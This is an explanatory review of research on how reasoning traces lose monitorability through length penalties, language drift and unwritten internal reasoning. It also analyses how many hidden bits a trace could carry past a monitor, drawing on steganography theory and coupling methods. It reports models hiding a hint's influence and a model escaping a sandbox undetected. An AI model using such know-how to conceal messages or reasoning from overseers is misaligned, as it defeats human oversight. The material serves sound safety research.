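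Some of the shortening comes from reinforcement learning itself. In *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), training with no length penalty cut a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average response from 9,988 tokens to 6,613 and raised accuracy from 42.3 to 45.7 percent. Adding a penalty cut the length to 4,367 tokens, with accuracy at 46.5 percent. A harsher penalty cut it to 2,930 tokens, but accuracy fell back to 42.7 percent.

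Too much pressure for brevity can make a model much less accurate. When Wei and colleagues raised $\lambda$ to 0.5, accuracy on their validation problems fell to around 37 percent, compared with 57 to 60 percent at moderate settings. Li and colleagues, who trained a model to insert skip markers in place of predictable steps, found that rewarding only correct answers and a high proportion of markers lowered accuracy on MATH-500 from 88 to 51 percent. It also made the traces longer, because the model produced so many markers. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) likewise reports that direct rewards for length can cause longer or repetitive traces, and finds that length matters most on questions the model gets right only some of the time.

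Methods that reward low token counts can shorten a trace without removing its redundant steps, according to *ChainPrune* (2026). The paper reports that merging steps with the same meaning cut tokens by 28.1 percent without lowering accuracy.

When Li and colleagues used a fuller set of rewards, training a model to write compressed traces saved far more tokens than deleting steps from finished ones. On GSM8K, deleting the most predictable 80 percent of steps from the 7B model's traces saved 1.3 percent of tokens, while training the same model saved 44 percent. Accuracy rose slightly in both cases. On the 2024 AIME, the training saved 57 percent of tokens, but accuracy fell from 63.3 to 57.1 percent. A trained model may do more of its reasoning internally, so a large saving doesn't prove that the omitted text had no function. The compression may also affect how well people can follow what remains.

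### Which percentages can be quoted

In Li and colleagues' study, a 7B model lost between 1 and 2 points of accuracy on about 130,000 mathematics problems when it answered from reasoning traces with the most predictable 80 percent of steps removed. This result does not show that 80 percent of reasoning is redundant, because the removed steps held between 27 and 55 percent of the tokens on MATH-500 and the AIME, and they were removed after the model had finished reasoning. The remaining steps could also still contain the answer.

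The 9 percent figure from the restored-activation experiment doesn't show that 91 percent of a trace is unnecessary. The commitment boundary for Gemma 4 would justify stopping after a fifth of the text only if something could reliably detect the boundary while the model is still writing.

One of the more careful estimates of how much text never needed to be written comes from the small InfoDensity model. On problems it solved both before and after training, its traces became 34 percent shorter. That figure covers only one model and four benchmarks, and other models started out wordier or terser. Headline reductions of about 50 percent are real savings in computing, but they include runs that hit the token limit, so they overstate how much surplus text an ordinary successful trace contains.

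None of these percentages measures how much hidden content a trace could carry, because that depends on how freely the text could have been worded. Li and colleagues deleted the steps with the least entropy, so the 40 percent of tokens they removed may account for a much smaller share of the possible choices in wording.

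## What shortening does to readability

Text that a model doesn't need may still help whoever reads the trace, because redundancy makes mistakes visible. A phone number has almost no redundancy, so copying one digit wrongly usually produces another plausible number, and the reader can't see the mistake. Written English is more redundant. Most strings of letters are not words, so a reader who sees "nummber" notices the error and knows what the writer meant.

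The four-letter language with the doubling rule works the same way. Its users write the message ABC as AABBCC. If AABACC arrives, the reader can tell from the mismatched pair that there is an error, but not whether the pair should be BB or AA. Writing every letter three times would let the reader choose the majority letter. Without the rule, changing the B in ABC to A gives AAC, which is a different valid message.

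In the pens trace, the sentence that begins with "Wait" is probably useless to the model, but it repeats the product 36. If the model had first written 38, a reader would notice the mismatch. A trace containing only "40 / 12, so 4" would reach the right answer, but a reader couldn't tell whether the model had rounded up on purpose.

How much a writer can safely leave out depends on the reader. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a trace can seem coherent and still skip steps that only a strong model can fill in. This matters if the monitor is weaker and cheaper than the model it checks.

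Readers can also follow every step and still not know which steps matter. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) defined a step's importance as how much including it changes the model's chance of success. They estimated this by having the model finish the problem many times, then trained another model to judge importance from the text. Training improved its judgments a lot on incorrect responses, but its score on correct ones stayed far from the best possible.

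### Traces that drift away from ordinary language

Reinforcement learning can make traces harder to read even when it doesn't reward brevity. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) gives several examples. A mild one is the idiosyncratic style of Anthropic's Claude models, in which "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land" means "Only owners can merge". The first version is longer than the second, so idiosyncratic style is a separate problem from terseness. In a worse example, METR, an organisation that tests AI models, evaluated GPT-5 and found lines such as "But forging above" and "Ear illusions" in its reasoning.

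DeepSeek's researchers reported that R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, wrote traces that were hard to read and switched between English and Chinese. Penalising the switching made the traces more readable but hurt performance. Sullivan and Koller note that bilingual people also switch languages, so the switching may not be a departure from human language.

The best evidence that models use text that people can't read comes from Jose (2025), whose work Sullivan and Koller summarise. Jose found that frontier reasoning models sometimes write illegible passages inside otherwise valid traces, and that removing those passages lowers accuracy considerably. This suggests that the passages help the model, but deleting them also disrupts the surrounding text. The evidence would be stronger if removing readable passages of the same length lowered accuracy less.

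None of this requires a hidden message. A trace can become unreadable simply because the training never rewarded readability.

Sullivan and Koller tried to prove when such drift can happen. They define it as

$$\text{LD}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\sum_{z,y} P(z,y \mid x)\,\ln\frac{P(z,y \mid x)}{\pi(z,y \mid x)}\right]$$

where $x$ is a question, $z$ a trace, $y$ an answer, $P$ the probabilities of what people would write and $\pi$ the model's probabilities. The sum is the extra cost of compressing human text with the model's probabilities instead of the right ones. If training rewards only correct answers, this drift has no upper limit, because the reward is the same whatever the trace looks like. Training a model to imitate a fixed set of texts does impose a limit.

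They also prove that any limit on drift limits the achievable reward, and conclude that readable traces may be incompatible with the best performance. The proof doesn't support that conclusion well, because their definition of drift counts changes in answers as well as wording. If people answer a question wrongly 10 percent of the time, and a model writes exactly as they do but errs only 1 percent of the time, its drift is 0.14 nats. At an error rate of 0.01 percent, the drift is 0.60 nats, and it grows without limit as the error rate approaches zero.

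Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the divergence can come entirely from the answers. But they argue that on problems people can't solve, a model that wrote human-like traces would have to follow wrong reasoning with right answers, so the words would no longer mean what they used to. A model could also, however, write a correct argument that few people would have thought of, and write it in plain English. That trace would be improbable as human writing but still readable.

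Researchers trained three small base models on GSM8K, either by reinforcement learning or by imitation of written solutions, with five runs of each. To measure readability, they showed other models the first part of a trace without the question and asked them to guess the answer that the trace's author would give. For the Llama and Gemma models, the reader models did worse with traces from reinforcement learning than with traces from imitation. They also did worse when the researchers compared versions of similar accuracy, so more frequent mistakes don't fully explain the difference.

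For the Qwen model, the difference was very close to zero. It could already solve most of the problems before training, and much of its improvement came from learning to stop after giving an answer. The other two models had to learn far more. Sullivan and Koller conclude that drift appears when a model has to discover new ways of reasoning, which would make frontier models harder to monitor. The results fit that explanation, but with only three models, some other difference between Qwen and the rest could be the cause. The comparison also involves two kinds of training, so part of the gap may come from imitation making traces easier to read.

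Models from different reinforcement-learning runs were also worse at reading one another's traces than models trained by imitation were, again except for Qwen. If this holds for larger models, a monitor trained the same way as the model it watches might not be able to interpret that model's own style.

### Length penalties and monitors

Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, tested whether pressure to be brief makes traces less useful to a monitor. They trained three open reasoning models, with four to eight billion parameters, on competition mathematics. The first method cut responses off at a fixed length, so a model that was still reasoning failed. The second put a target length in the prompt and penalised responses for being longer or shorter. The third rewarded correct responses for being shorter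 than other attempts at the same problem.

The researchers then added something to a question that could sway the model's answer. Another AI model, the monitor, read only the trace and judged whether the addition had swayed the answer. In one test, the models advised users whose opinions they could learn or infer, for example from emails or browsing history. Some traces were 70 percent shorter than before training, but no monitoring score fell by more than 0.08 (a perfect monitor would score 1). Even the shortest traces began with a summary of the user's profile and connected the answer to the user's views.

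In the other test, a medical question included a sentence in favour of a wrong answer, such as a claim that most of the doctor's colleagues favoured it. Most scores again fell by 0.1 or less. But all three models' scores fell by more than 0.2 when the prompt specified only 512 tokens, and the four-billion-parameter Qwen model's score dropped from 0.87 to 0.62.

How much a model's traces had shortened relative to its own earlier ones predicted these losses, but the number of tokens did not. With the 512-token target, the Olmo model wrote longer traces than the eight-billion-parameter Qwen model did after training with a fixed cut-off, yet Olmo's monitoring score was 0.49 and Qwen's was 0.83. A model that was always terse may have learned to include the important things, while one forced to cut most of its usual text has to leave something out.

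The misleading sentence's influence became hidden in two ways. At the 512-token target, the larger Qwen model often stopped mentioning the sentence, and the monitor judged that the model had ignored it in 40 percent of responses, up from 6 percent. The smaller model mentioned the sentence as if it merely agreed with a medical argument in 37 percent of responses, up from 11 percent. In either case, a monitor has nothing to decode, because the model has left out the reason for its answer or given a misleading account of it.

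Lewis-Lim and colleagues also measured how much a trace helps an observer predict the model's answers to similar questions:

$$\text{gain} = \frac{a_{\text{with trace}} - a_{\text{without trace}}}{1 - a_{\text{without trace}}}$$

Here $a$ is the share of correct predictions. If a trace raises this share from 60 to 72 percent, it adds 12 of the 40 available percentage points, a gain of 30 percent. After training for brevity, the gain fell significantly in 11 of 15 cases. For the Olmo model, the gain dropped from 38 to about 21 percent when a length target shortened the traces by around 70 percent.

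Most of the loss came from the models becoming less consistent, rather than from the missing text. The same question could get different answers on different attempts, and a trace can't help an observer predict answers that vary at random. Changes in the gain correlated much more strongly with changes in consistency (0.87) than with changes in length (0.46). One Qwen model's traces became 65 percent shorter while its gain rose from 29.8 to 33.1 percent.

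Earlier results were mixed too. According to Lewis-Lim and colleagues, Kaufmann and colleagues (2026) predicted that length penalties would reduce monitorability and confirmed it in toy tasks, while MacDermott and colleagues (2025) found no consistent effect from a penalty on the number of words. In the MacDermott study, some models learned to avoid the penalty by reasoning in Chinese. Chinese doesn't put spaces between words, so a simple word counter probably counted whole sentences as single words. An English speaker couldn't read such traces, even though the models were exploiting a counting rule and had no need to hide anything.

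Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, worked with a much larger model, GPT-OSS-120B. They penalised long responses only on questions the model found easy, meaning those where every attempt was correct. A judge model gave each trace two ratings from 0 to 4, one for whether a person could follow it and one for whether it contained all the reasoning needed to reach the answer. The score below is the square root of the product of the two ratings.

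| Questions | Before | After 100 updates | After 200 updates | Loss later recovered | Token savings kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 3.79 | 3.62 | 3.48 | 56% | 80% |
| AIME 2024–2025 | 3.87 | 3.73 | 3.63 | 24% | 73% |
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 3.96 | 3.91 | 3.87 | 42% | 82% |

The scores fell steadily, but by at most 0.31 points out of 4. They are only opinions about the text, so a monitor might miss misbehaviour in a trace that scores 3.9 or catch it in one that scores 3.

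The last two columns show what happened when Anwar and colleagues trained the shortened model further, with a reward for traces that carry information about the output:

$$r_i = \frac{1}{|o_i|}\left[\ln \pi(o_i \mid x, z_i) - \ln \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\pi(o_i \mid x, z_k)\right]$$

This reward compares the probability of an output $o_i$ after its own trace $z_i$ with its average probability after all $n$ traces sampled for the same question $x$, and divides the result by the output's length. For example, if there are two traces and an output has a probability of 0.9 after its own and 0.1 after the other, the average is 0.5, so the part in brackets is ln(0.9/0.5), or 0.59 nats. If the output is equally likely after both traces, the reward is zero, because the trace has no effect on what the model does.

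A model could also earn this reward with a private code, in which a trace that means nothing to people determines the output. Anwar and colleagues therefore penalised the model for changing which outputs follow a given trace, which discourages it from attaching new meanings to old text. They don't regard this as a guarantee against codes. But much of the readability came back while the traces stayed far shorter than the originals, so some of the loss was avoidable.

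### How a model can compute without writing

Shortening can also leave a readable trace that contains less of the reasoning, because the model does more of the work internally. A language model has a fixed number of layers, and results never move back down from a higher layer to a lower one, so a calculation in which each step depends on the previous one eventually runs out of layers. Writing a token avoids this limit because the token goes back in at the first layer, and the model can start a new pass using the result.

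Extra tokens can help even if they mean nothing, because each one gives the model another position to calculate at. For example, to find out whether any two of 20 numbers add up to 100, the model could check different pairs at different positions, 190 pairs in all, and then combine the results. Meaningless tokens would help much less with squaring a number ten times in a row, because each squaring needs the previous result.

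Researchers call these meaningless additions filler tokens. In 2024, Pfau and colleagues found that filler tokens improved performance on tasks that divide into parallel parts, but only for models trained to use them. By 2025, Greenblatt had found that recent frontier models could benefit without that training. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) reviews this history and reports tests on 13 models.

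Each model had to answer without a reasoning trace after seeing ten worked examples. In the filler condition, the numbers from 1 to 100 appeared between the question and the answer, both in the examples and in the test. The table shows accuracy in percent for some of the models.

| Model | Nested arithmetic, without → with filler | Four-digit multiplication, without → with filler |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8 → 57.0 | 71.8 → 81.8 |
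| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0 → 61.7 | 96.0 → 97.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5 → 32.7 | 70.6 → 77.9 |
| GLM-5 | 11.9 → 13.4 | 42.2 → 39.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0 → 9.7 | 69.6 → 69.2 |

On arithmetic, only Gemini 3 Flash and the three Claude models gained more than 3 points. Claude Opus 4.6 gained 30, but its interface didn't let the researchers insert the filler themselves, so that figure is less reliable. The best filler also varied. For example, counting didn't help Qwen3-235B with multiplication, but some other sequences did.

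Not all of the benefit of filler comes from extra calculation. In one multiplication test, Baherwani and colleagues blocked the filler positions from using any earlier text, including the question, and the improvement remained, so the model can't have been using those positions to work on the problem. Filler may also change how the model distributes its attention or the form of its answer. The gains are small compared with those from writing out the reasoning.

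In another test, Baherwani and colleagues told Claude Opus 4.5 to answer "N/A" whenever the product was odd. It did so in 33.5 percent of those cases without filler and 44.5 percent with it, and its accuracy on the other multiplications didn't fall. The rule is fairly easy to follow because a product is odd only when both numbers are odd, which can be seen from their last digits without multiplying. Filler didn't significantly help with two rules involving remainders after division by 3 and 7.

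Attempts to strengthen the ability mostly failed. Neither reinforcement learning nor training on examples gave Qwen3-235B a benefit from filler that lasted at test time. Related training, including a penalty on length, also failed to make the model hide work on one question inside its reasoning about another.

### Newer models need less text

Models are getting better at reasoning with no filler and no trace. AISI measured this with mathematics problems, and rated the difficulty of each by how long it would take a student who is good at competition mathematics. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take such a student about 40 minutes, without writing any steps. The best earlier model in the tests solved problems that would take the student about 6 minutes.

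OpenAI found that this ability improves as the base model's perplexity falls, that is, as the model gets better at predicting text before it is trained to reason. The forum post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects more evidence for the link and urges all frontier labs to publish their own figures. Better prediction is the central aim of pretraining, so developers can't easily avoid this side effect. But many other things also change between model generations as perplexity falls, so the correlation alone doesn't establish that better prediction is the cause.

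OpenAI says some changes in architecture also help. draganover mentions press reports that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, a model that runs each token through the same layers several times. If the reports are right, the model can do more dependent steps per token and has less need to write down intermediate results.

A length penalty probably becomes riskier as models get better at solving problems without writing out the steps. Training favors keeping the steps when a model would fail and lose the reward without them, but a model that can do them internally loses nothing by leaving them out. Lewis-Lim and colleagues tested models with at most eight billion parameters, so their reassuring results may not carry over to models that can do far more without a trace.

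Long traces may also make it harder for models to leave content out of their reasoning. When AISI told models to omit particular content, recent models did better than older ones but, according to 凤凰网科技, still struggled when the reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words. A model that wrote less would have fewer chances to slip. The tests used explicit instructions, so they don't show how often models leave things out on their own.

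Monitoring only a model's actions is not an adequate replacement for reading its traces. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* says that reading traces could be far more effective than watching actions and outputs alone. In AISI's weakest simulated sandbox (an environment that restricts what a model can do), a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 without its safeguards escaped undetected in 45 percent of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. 凤凰网科技 reports that the 45 percent figure excludes the 64 percent of runs in which the model refused, and that the monitor caught nearly all escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

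### Unwritten reasoning takes up no room

Internal reasoning doesn't depend on freedom in how the trace is worded. Claude Opus 4.5 multiplied more accurately after the numbers from 1 to 100, even though they were the same for every question, so their entropy was zero and they couldn't carry any hidden information. Measuring how much a trace could conceal therefore wouldn't detect this kind of reasoning, and rewording the trace to destroy hidden messages wouldn't stop it.

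The model's activations may be more revealing. Baherwani and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict the correct answer from Qwen3-235B's activations at the filler positions. On a task of counting variables in code, the classifiers did better when the filler was a list of animals, which helped the model a lot, than when it was the Fibonacci numbers, which helped only a little. The activations at those positions contained information about the answer, though the model may not have used it.

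## How many hidden bits a trace could hold

A message hidden in a trace, unlike reasoning that is never written down, takes up room in the text, so its size is limited. Hidden capacity is the number of concealed bits a text can carry under a stated limit on detectability, and the mathematics for calculating it predates language models.

### The prisoners' problem

The standard setting comes from *The Prisoners' Problem and the Subliminal Channel* (Simmons, 1984). Alice and Bob are in prison and want to plan an escape. They can exchange letters, but a warden reads every one and will separate them at the first sign of a secret message. Encryption doesn't help, because an encrypted letter looks suspicious. Alice has to hide her message in a letter that looks ordinary. With reasoning traces, the trace is the letter and the monitor is the warden. Alice and Bob could be two people, two AI systems,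 or one model at an earlier and a later point in its reasoning.

Simmons's solution hid the secret message in extra bits that let the recipient check who had written each open message. These bits were redundant because they added nothing to the open message, but they could carry a secret because the warden could not predict them without breaking the underlying cipher. According to Simmons, in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, using some of the bits this way weakened the check but left the open message unchanged. If the prisoners had 20 such bits and used 5 for the secret, a forger's chance of passing the check would rise from about one in a million to one in 33,000.

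### Measuring how ordinary a text looks

Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, treated the warden's task as a statistical test. The cover distribution $P_C$ gives the probabilities of the texts that Alice would write if she had nothing to hide, and $P_S$ gives the probabilities of the texts she writes when she hides something. Cachin measured the difference by

$$D(P_C \,\|\, P_S) = \sum_x P_C(x)\,\log_2\frac{P_C(x)}{P_S(x)}$$

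This divergence is the same kind of quantity as the extra bits needed to compress a text using the wrong probabilities. Suppose Alice normally starts a sentence with "So" 90 percent of the time and "Thus" 10 percent of the time, but uses each half the time when she has a secret to send. The divergence is then 0.53 bits per sentence.

A divergence of zero means the two distributions are identical, so no statistical test can help the warden do better than guessing whether the letter contains a secret. Cachin called this perfect security.

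When the divergence is above zero, it limits how well the warden can detect secrets. A warden who never accuses an innocent prisoner must miss at least a fraction $2^{-D}$ of the letters that contain secrets. This minimum is 93 percent at a divergence of 0.1 bits, 50 percent at 1 bit and 0.1 percent at 10 bits. The divergences of independent letters add up, so a hundred letters at 0.1 bits each expose Alice as much as one letter at 10 bits.

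The measure depends on what counts as ordinary, as Cachin pointed out. If the prisoners normally sent each other strings of random bits, Alice could send an encrypted message instead and the divergence would be zero, but no warden would allow such letters. The same problem could arise if traces drift away from readable language and developers come to accept illegible passages as normal. Those passages would then be part of the cover distribution, and their unpredictability would leave room for hidden content.

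### Why entropy sets the limit

The information that a text $S$ gives about a secret $M$ is the entropy of the text minus whatever uncertainty about the text remains once the secret is known:

$$I(M;S) = H(S) - H(S \mid M) \le H(S)$$

If the concealment is perfect, $S$ has the same distribution as an ordinary text $C$, so $H(S) = H(C)$. The hidden message therefore can't exceed the entropy of the ordinary text. If a model's traces for some question have 500 bits of entropy, nobody can use one of them to send 600 bits reliably without changing how the traces are distributed.

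The more statistical redundancy a text has, the less room it has for a hidden message, as in the toy language with synonyms. If a model always wrote the same trace for a question, the trace would have zero entropy and couldn't carry a hidden message without changing.

Training that makes a model more predictable therefore lowers the limit per token. In the reinforcement learning runs where entropy fell by 73 percent, this limit fell by the same proportion. The limit for a whole trace also depends on its length, so if entropy per token halved and the trace became twice as long, the total limit would stay the same.

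Schroeder de Witt, Sokota and colleagues (2022), in *Perfectly Secure Steganography Using Minimum Entropy Coupling*, worked out what a sender must do to get the most from this room. Take a secret $X$ that has been encrypted so that it looks like random bits. A coupling is a joint distribution of secrets and texts that leaves the probabilities of each unchanged. The researchers proved that a hiding method is perfectly secure exactly when it amounts to a coupling. The information it carries is

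$$I(X;S) = H(X) + H(S) - H(X,S)$$

The first two terms are fixed, so the best coupling is the one with the lowest joint entropy $H(X,S)$, called a minimum entropy coupling.

Suppose the secret is a fair coin toss and the text is a single word, with odds of 90 to 10 between "So" and "Thus". The toss has 1 bit of entropy and the word has 0.47. If they are unrelated, their joint entropy is 1.47 bits and the word reveals nothing about the toss. The lowest joint entropy that preserves both sets of odds is 1.36 bits, so the word can reveal at most 0.11 bits. This is well below the limit of 0.47 bits set by the word's entropy, because a 50/50 toss cannot fully determine a word with 90/10 odds.

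Longer texts offer many more pairings, and the loss per word can shrink towards zero. *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* (2008) proved that, for any source with limited memory, the hidden bits per unit of text can approach the source's entropy, even if the sender knows only how far back that memory reaches.

Finding the exact minimum joint entropy is computationally infeasible for large problems, but fast approximations come within one bit of it. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues tested one approximation with GPT-2, a speech model and an image model. Its divergence was no larger than the computer's rounding errors, while those of three earlier methods were mostly many orders of magnitude larger. It also generally hid more bits per token than those methods, although the version that hid the most took about ten times as long to run as the model.

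The entropy limit is a useful check on published figures. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues write that 30 seconds of synthetic speech could hide 225 kilobytes, but they almost certainly meant kilobits. Their speech model had 0.35 bits of entropy per token and produced 24,000 tokens per second, so 30 seconds of speech could hide at most 252,000 bits, or about 32 kilobytes.

More recent work has narrowed the remaining gap. *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* (2026) says that minimum entropy coupling preserves the text's probabilities exactly, but causes occasional bit errors and is too slow with a language model's full vocabulary. Pang and Bai (2026), in *Provably Secure Steganography Based on List Decoding*, proposed a method whose capacity approaches the entropy of the generated text. They also note that language models tend to give one next token a very high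 probability, and the text's low entropy severely limits how much any such method can hide.

### How much of the room is free wording

The entropy of a text includes uncertainty about what it will say as well as how it will say it. In the toy language with synonyms, the text always settled the meaning. Real text can be ambiguous, so the general version of the equation is

$$H(\text{text}) = I(\text{text};\text{meaning}) + H(\text{text} \mid \text{meaning})$$

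The first term is what the text reveals about the meaning, and the second is phrasing freedom.

Suppose a model solves the pens problem by division half the time and by adding up packs the other half, and has four equally likely wordings for each method. Its trace has 3 bits of entropy, 1 from the method and 2 from the wording. A sender who keeps these probabilities unchanged can hide 3 bits undetectably, but the secret then determines which method appears in the trace. If the visible reasoning must be the same as it would have been without the secret, the sender can hide only 2 bits, in the wording.

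In Cachin's example, Alice is allowed to send a certain image, and she always sends one chosen at random from a set of images that look identical to it. If the set has 1,024 images, she can hide 10 bits without changing anything the warden can see, even if the warden knows the entire set.

Sentences are harder to sort into such sets. The forum post *Steganography in Chain of Thought Reasoning* calls phrasing freedom the "null space" of language and lists "I'm hungry", "My stomach is grumbling", "I could use a snack" and "It's time for lunch" as ways to say roughly the same thing. If they were equally likely and fully interchangeable, choosing among them would encode 2 bits. But one commenter objected that people read differences into such phrasings, including clues about the speaker's mood. Counting more of these differences as meaning leaves less freedom in phrasing.

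Keeping the meaning fixed seems to leave much less room for hidden bits. In *StegoGuard-LM*, Dimgba and Williams (2026) tested messages hidden in the choice of synonyms, and note that a reply may contain few words that have a suitable synonym.

Shportko (2026), in *Kolmogorov Complexity Bounds for LLM Steganography and a Perplexity-Based Detection Proxy*, had a model rewrite sentences so that each evoked one of eight colours, which encodes 3 bits per sentence. After allowing for errors, the method carried about 39 bits per kilobyte of text. At one bit per character, a kilobyte of English has around 1,000 bits of entropy, so the method used about 4 percent of it. This figure may overstate how much rewording alone can hide, because at least one rewrite also changed the meaning. To suggest red, it turned "months of effort" into "months of bloodshed and effort".

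This result comes from one method, and a better method might find more. Shportko also gives a proof that hiding a payload without changing the meaning always makes a text more complex. But the proof's definition of "the same meaning" is so strict that each meaning has only a small, fixed number of possible wordings, too few to hide a sizeable payload.

### An estimate for one reasoning model

The entropy measurements of Qwen3-8B's traces, covered earlier, allow a rough calculation. Wang and colleagues found that 20 percent of tokens had more than 0.672 nats of entropy, which is 0.97 bits. Even if the other 80 percent had none at all, the average would be at least

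$$0.20 \times 0.97 \approx 0.19 \text{ bits per token}$$

The entropy of a trace is the sum of its tokens' entropies, each measured given the text before it. A trace of 10,000 tokens therefore has at least about 1,900 bits of entropy. That is enough for about 140 four-digit door codes at 13.3 bits each, or some 300 words of English compressed to one bit per character.

The true entropy is probably a good deal higher, because many tokens in the uncertain fifth will be well above the threshold. Average entropies from other models, scaled to the same length, vary widely:

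| Model and problems | Bits per token | Bits in 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GSM8K | 0.13 | 1,300 |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME | at least 0.19 | at least 1,900 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B, MATH-500 | 0.65 | 6,500 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B, GSM8K | 0.81 | 8,100 |
| QwQ-32B, mixed traces | at least 1.08 | at least 10,800 |

The entropy is at least 1,900 bits, and it is the most anyone could hide undetectably. The usable capacity could still be far below 1,900 bits, or even zero, for several reasons.

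Part of the entropy is uncertainty about meaning rather than wording. Nobody knows how large that part is in these traces, but if wording accounted for only a quarter of the 1,900 bits, a sender who kept the meaning of the visible reasoning unchanged could hide fewer than 500.

The entropy also depends on the temperature. Wang and colleagues generated the traces at temperature 1, but developers often run models at lower temperatures, which reduce the entropy. With greedy decoding, where the system always picks the most probable token, the same question always produces the same trace, so the entropy is zero.

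Methods that approach the limit also require both the sender and the receiver to calculate the full probabilities at every token. In practice, both need the same model and the same prompt, including everything the model read before it began to write. Pang and Bai explicitly do not consider other situations. A receiver who sees the trace but not the model's instructions could not reconstruct the probabilities, so the two sides would have to use a simpler convention, which would usually carry less hidden information and change the text more.

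Finally, errors reduce capacity. Dimgba and Williams note that the receiver's software may split the text into different tokens than the sender's did, which can garble the message. In Shportko's experiment, a second model recovered the right colour 95.7 percent of the time, and the errors reduced capacity from 3 bits per sentence to about 2.6. When another model paraphrased the text, capacity fell from 39 to about 14 bits per kilobyte. Cachin's theory and minimum entropy coupling both assume a warden who reads the letters but never alters them.

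### Imperfect concealment and the square-root law

A sender who knows the cover distribution exactly can conceal a message perfectly. *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers* (2009) argues that nobody knows the distribution of complicated material such as photographs that exactly, so senders will probably never achieve perfect concealment in it. The amount of content a sender can safely hide grows in direct proportion to the amount of cover when concealment is perfect, but only with the square root of that amount when it is imperfect.

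Hidden changes accumulate faster than the random variation that could mask them. Suppose a long text has 10,000 places where a writer picks "So" or "Right" with even odds. "So" will appear about 5,000 times, with a standard deviation of 50. A clumsy hiding method might make "So" come up 60 percent of the time at the places it uses. If it uses 100 places, the expected count rises by 10, which is well within normal variation. If it uses 2,000, the expected count rises by 200, or four standard deviations, and anyone who counts will notice.

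With 40,000 places, the standard deviation only doubles, to 100, so the method would stand out just as much if it used 4,000 places. *Information-Theoretic Limits for Steganography in Multimedia* (2021) describes the same relationship, in which four times as much cover allows only twice as much hidden content for the same risk of detection, so the safe rate per unit of cover is halved.

The divergence gives the general rule. If a method uses $m$ of $n$ places, the divergence per place is roughly proportional to $(m/n)^2$, so the total is

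$$D \approx k\,n\left(\frac{m}{n}\right)^2 = k\,\frac{m^2}{n}$$

where $k$ depends on how clumsy the method is. Keeping the total constant means keeping $m$ proportional to $\sqrt{n}$.

Ker (2010), in *Capacity of (Imperfect) Stegosystems*, proved a precise version for covers made of independent random bits. If the payload grows faster than $\sqrt{n}$, a long enough cover allows arbitrarily accurate detection. If it grows more slowly, every detector eventually becomes almost useless. A sender who hides a fixed number of bits per token, however small, will therefore eventually be caught unless the concealment is perfect. Under mild conditions, the law also applies to a payload spread over many separate covers, so a monitor could pool evidence from the millions of traces a model writes. Ker also found that even square-root growth requires the secret key shared by sender and receiver to grow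 at least in proportion to the payload.

The 2009 paper extended the proof to covers in which each symbol depends on the one before, provided the changes are independent. Words in natural language depend on much longer stretches of text, so neither proof covers reasoning traces directly. *Reliable Deniable Communication* (2013) recommends treating such results with caution, since some models of the problem give linear growth and the disagreement seems to be about which hiding methods are realistic. Ker (2017), in *The square root law of steganography*, still describes the law as a robust rule of thumb for imperfect methods.

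A sender with a language model may be able to escape the square root law. *Covert Communication in the Presence of an Uninformed Jammer* (2016) explains that hidden content can grow linearly when the sender writes the cover instead of altering an existing one. Someone who generates text with a language model can do this and, unlike a photographer, knows the exact probability of every possible next symbol. If the warden defines ordinary text as whatever this model writes at this temperature, the sender can match it. A hundred times as much text would then allow a hundred times as much hidden content, compared with only ten times as much under imperfect concealment.

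### What deletable text adds

Suppose a third of a 10,000-token trace could be removed without changing the answer. If the sender fills those 3,300 tokens with the sort of text the model would have written there anyway, they can hold about 630 bits, at the average rate of 0.19 bits per token. The 1,900 bits of entropy in the whole trace already include these 630.

The sender could fit in far more by replacing the deletable tokens with less predictable text. Stories from Reddit carried about 3.7 bits per token in the measurements described earlier, so 3,300 tokens of similar text could hold roughly 12,000 bits. The final answer might not change, because the model can do without the original tokens, but a monitor would find a story where it expected arithmetic.

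Subtler edits can be just as easy to detect. Cachin describes a case in which ordinary messages are random strings of bits with an even number of ones. A hiding method changes at most two bits but always leaves an odd number of ones, so the warden can detect the secret with certainty by counting them, however long the string is. Similarly, if a model always checks its arithmetic before answering, a trace without the check stands out, even though the answer never depended on the check.

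Deletable text gives the sender one advantage, which is that a secret can influence what the text says without putting the answer at risk. For example, the secret could determine whether the model checks a sum by multiplying or by adding. In passages that the model needs, the secret can safely influence only the wording. Deletable text therefore lets the sender use some of the entropy in the trace's meaning. To stay undetected, the sender must still make each kind of check appear as often as it normally would, so the number of hidden bits can't exceed the entropy of the trace.

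### Who is doing the hiding

The limits apply differently depending on whether the sender is someone who controls how tokens are picked or the model itself.

A language model produces probabilities for the next token, and separate software picks a token at random according to them. Someone who controls that software can make the picks depend on a secret without changing the model's weights. Pang and Bai's method works this way, replacing only the sampling step. The results about perfect concealment and linear growth apply most directly to this kind of sender, who can read the exact cover distribution off the model. The sender could be a dishonest operator or an intruder, and the model itself need not be able to hide anything. This sender could hide nothing under greedy decoding, which makes no random picks.

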